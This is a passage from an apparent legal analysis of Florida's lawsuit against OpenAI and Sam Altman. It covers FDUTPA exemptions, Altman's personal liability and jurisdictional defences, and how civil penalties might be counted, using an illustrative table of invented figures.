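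Another exemption covers publishers, broadcasters and others who spread information "on behalf of others" without actually knowing that it violates the statute. It would cover a newspaper that unknowingly prints a dishonest car dealer's advertisement, for example. The wording resembles Section 230, but the protection is narrower because a publisher with actual knowledge loses it. The Florida Senate text also makes an exception for section 501.2041, part of the social media law that Florida defended in *Moody*.

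This exemption does not fit ChatGPT's ordinary replies well. When a teenager asks about drugs and ChatGPT composes an answer, OpenAI is not circulating that answer for anyone else. The exemption might cover an outside company's advertisement displayed in the app, but the state's complaint isn't about such advertisements. The exemption also doesn't help with OpenAI's own marketing, so the defense is weak for nearly everything in Counts I through III.

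The exemption for personal injury and death claims is more useful to OpenAI. OpenAI may use it to block FDUTPA damages for the deaths in the complaint, and may also argue that Counts I and II are really personal injury claims because so many of their facts concern deaths.

That broader argument is open to dispute. The exemption refers to the type of claim, and a request for penalties or a court order does not compensate anyone for an injury. If a death could never be evidence of an unfair practice, the attorney general could sue over an overpriced product but not over a deadly one. The state would still be wise to emphasize losses outside the exemption, such as money spent on subscriptions or a child's data. Cognitive decline and addiction are less clearly personal injuries, though OpenAI has a good argument that they qualify.

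### Altman's personal liability

The state sued Altman on every count except fraud. A chief executive is not automatically liable for what a company does, but can be liable for their own wrongdoing while working for it. In *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008), Florida's Fifth District held that a plaintiff can sue a corporate officer under FDUTPA who participated directly in the improper dealings. FDUTPA's penalty provision also covers "any agent or employee" of a company who willfully breaks the law (Florida Senate, *2023 Florida Statutes*).

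The state's most specific allegation is that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. If that is true, he took part in the decision behind the claims of careless testing. The state also alleges more broadly that he approved ChatGPT's features, but it gives little detail about any particular one. On Count III, the state can quote Altman's promise of Ph.D.-level experts. It has less to connect him with Count IV, since the complaint describes no decision he made about collecting data from young children.

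Altman can also object that a Florida court has no power over him because he lives in California. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), a crime victim sued the president of the company that owned the 7-Eleven chain over security at a Florida store. The Florida Supreme Court ruled that his work as an executive in Texas did not give Florida's courts power over him personally. This rule, known as the corporate shield doctrine, does not protect an executive who commits fraud or other intentional misconduct.

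The state anticipated this defense by alleging that Altman "actively and personally participated" in misconduct that reached Florida. But it did not name him in the fraud count, and negligence is not intentional misconduct. Altman can file a sworn statement denying the connection to Florida, and the state would have to respond with its own evidence. His defense is arguable, and stronger on Counts V through VIII than on the deception claims.

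Florida's appellate rules allow an immediate appeal from a ruling on whether a court has power over a defendant, so Altman could take this objection to the Sixth District long before OpenAI could appeal on Section 230. The judges would decide only whether the court has power over him. He loses the objection if he doesn't raise it in his first motion or answer.

Some of the OpenAI companies may also object to being named in the suit. The state says OpenAI Global belongs in the case because it is the direct parent of OpenAI OpCo and benefits from its work. Florida law generally does not make a parent company liable just because it owns a profitable subsidiary, so the state may need to describe what OpenAI Global itself did.

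### How the penalties add up

Only the four FDUTPA counts carry civil penalties. For illustration, if a judge found 20,000 willful violations and imposed the maximum of $10,000 for each, the penalties would total $200 million.

The statute does not define how to count violations, and the choice of unit greatly changes the result. The numbers in this table are invented, although the state alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, including tens of thousands under 13.

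| What counts as one violation | Assumed number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each misleading advertisement | 50 | $500,000 |
| Each child under 13 whose data OpenAI collected | 20,000 | $200 million |
| Each conversation with those children, at ten per child | 200,000 | $2 billion |
| Each Florida user who saw a misleading advertisement | 1,000,000 | $10 billion |

The total also depends on which counts survive. If only Count IV survived, the penalty would depend on the number of children or conversations. If OpenAI defeated Count IV but lost Count III, the maximum on these assumptions could be as little as $500,000 or as much as $10 billion, depending on whether the judge counted advertisements or the people who saw them. If all four FDUTPA counts failed, there would be no FDUTPA penalties, even if the state won on negligence.

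The state might also seek separate penalties for the same conduct under several counts. Counting 20,000 children under both Count I and Count IV would double the total from $200 million to $400 million. OpenAI would have a good objection, because the state accuses it in both counts of violating the same section of FDUTPA through largely the same conduct.

The Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024) set a higher maximum of $15,000 for a willful violation that victimizes someone aged 60 or over or a person with a disability. Disability includes a mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, which could cover some of the vulnerable users Florida describes. Florida does not invoke this provision in its complaint. If the state added it and proved 1,000 such violations, the maximum for those violations would rise from $10 million to $15 million.

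These figures are maximums, and judges often impose much less. In a California case over pelvic mesh implants, a trial judge counted every misleading communication by Johnson & Johnson as a violation but set the penalty at $1,250 for each, half the legal maximum. In 2022 an appeals court removed the violations based on sales conversations because the state had not proved what the company's representatives said in them. That left a total penalty of about $302 million.

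Florida's statute lets a judge waive the penalty if a company has already fully repaid the people it harmed. The U.S. Constitution's ban on excessive fines, which applies to the states, also forbids a penalty grossly out of proportion to the offense. OpenAI would have a serious objection to a $10 billion penalty over a few advertisements, but a much weaker one to $200 million for knowingly collecting data from 20,000 young children.
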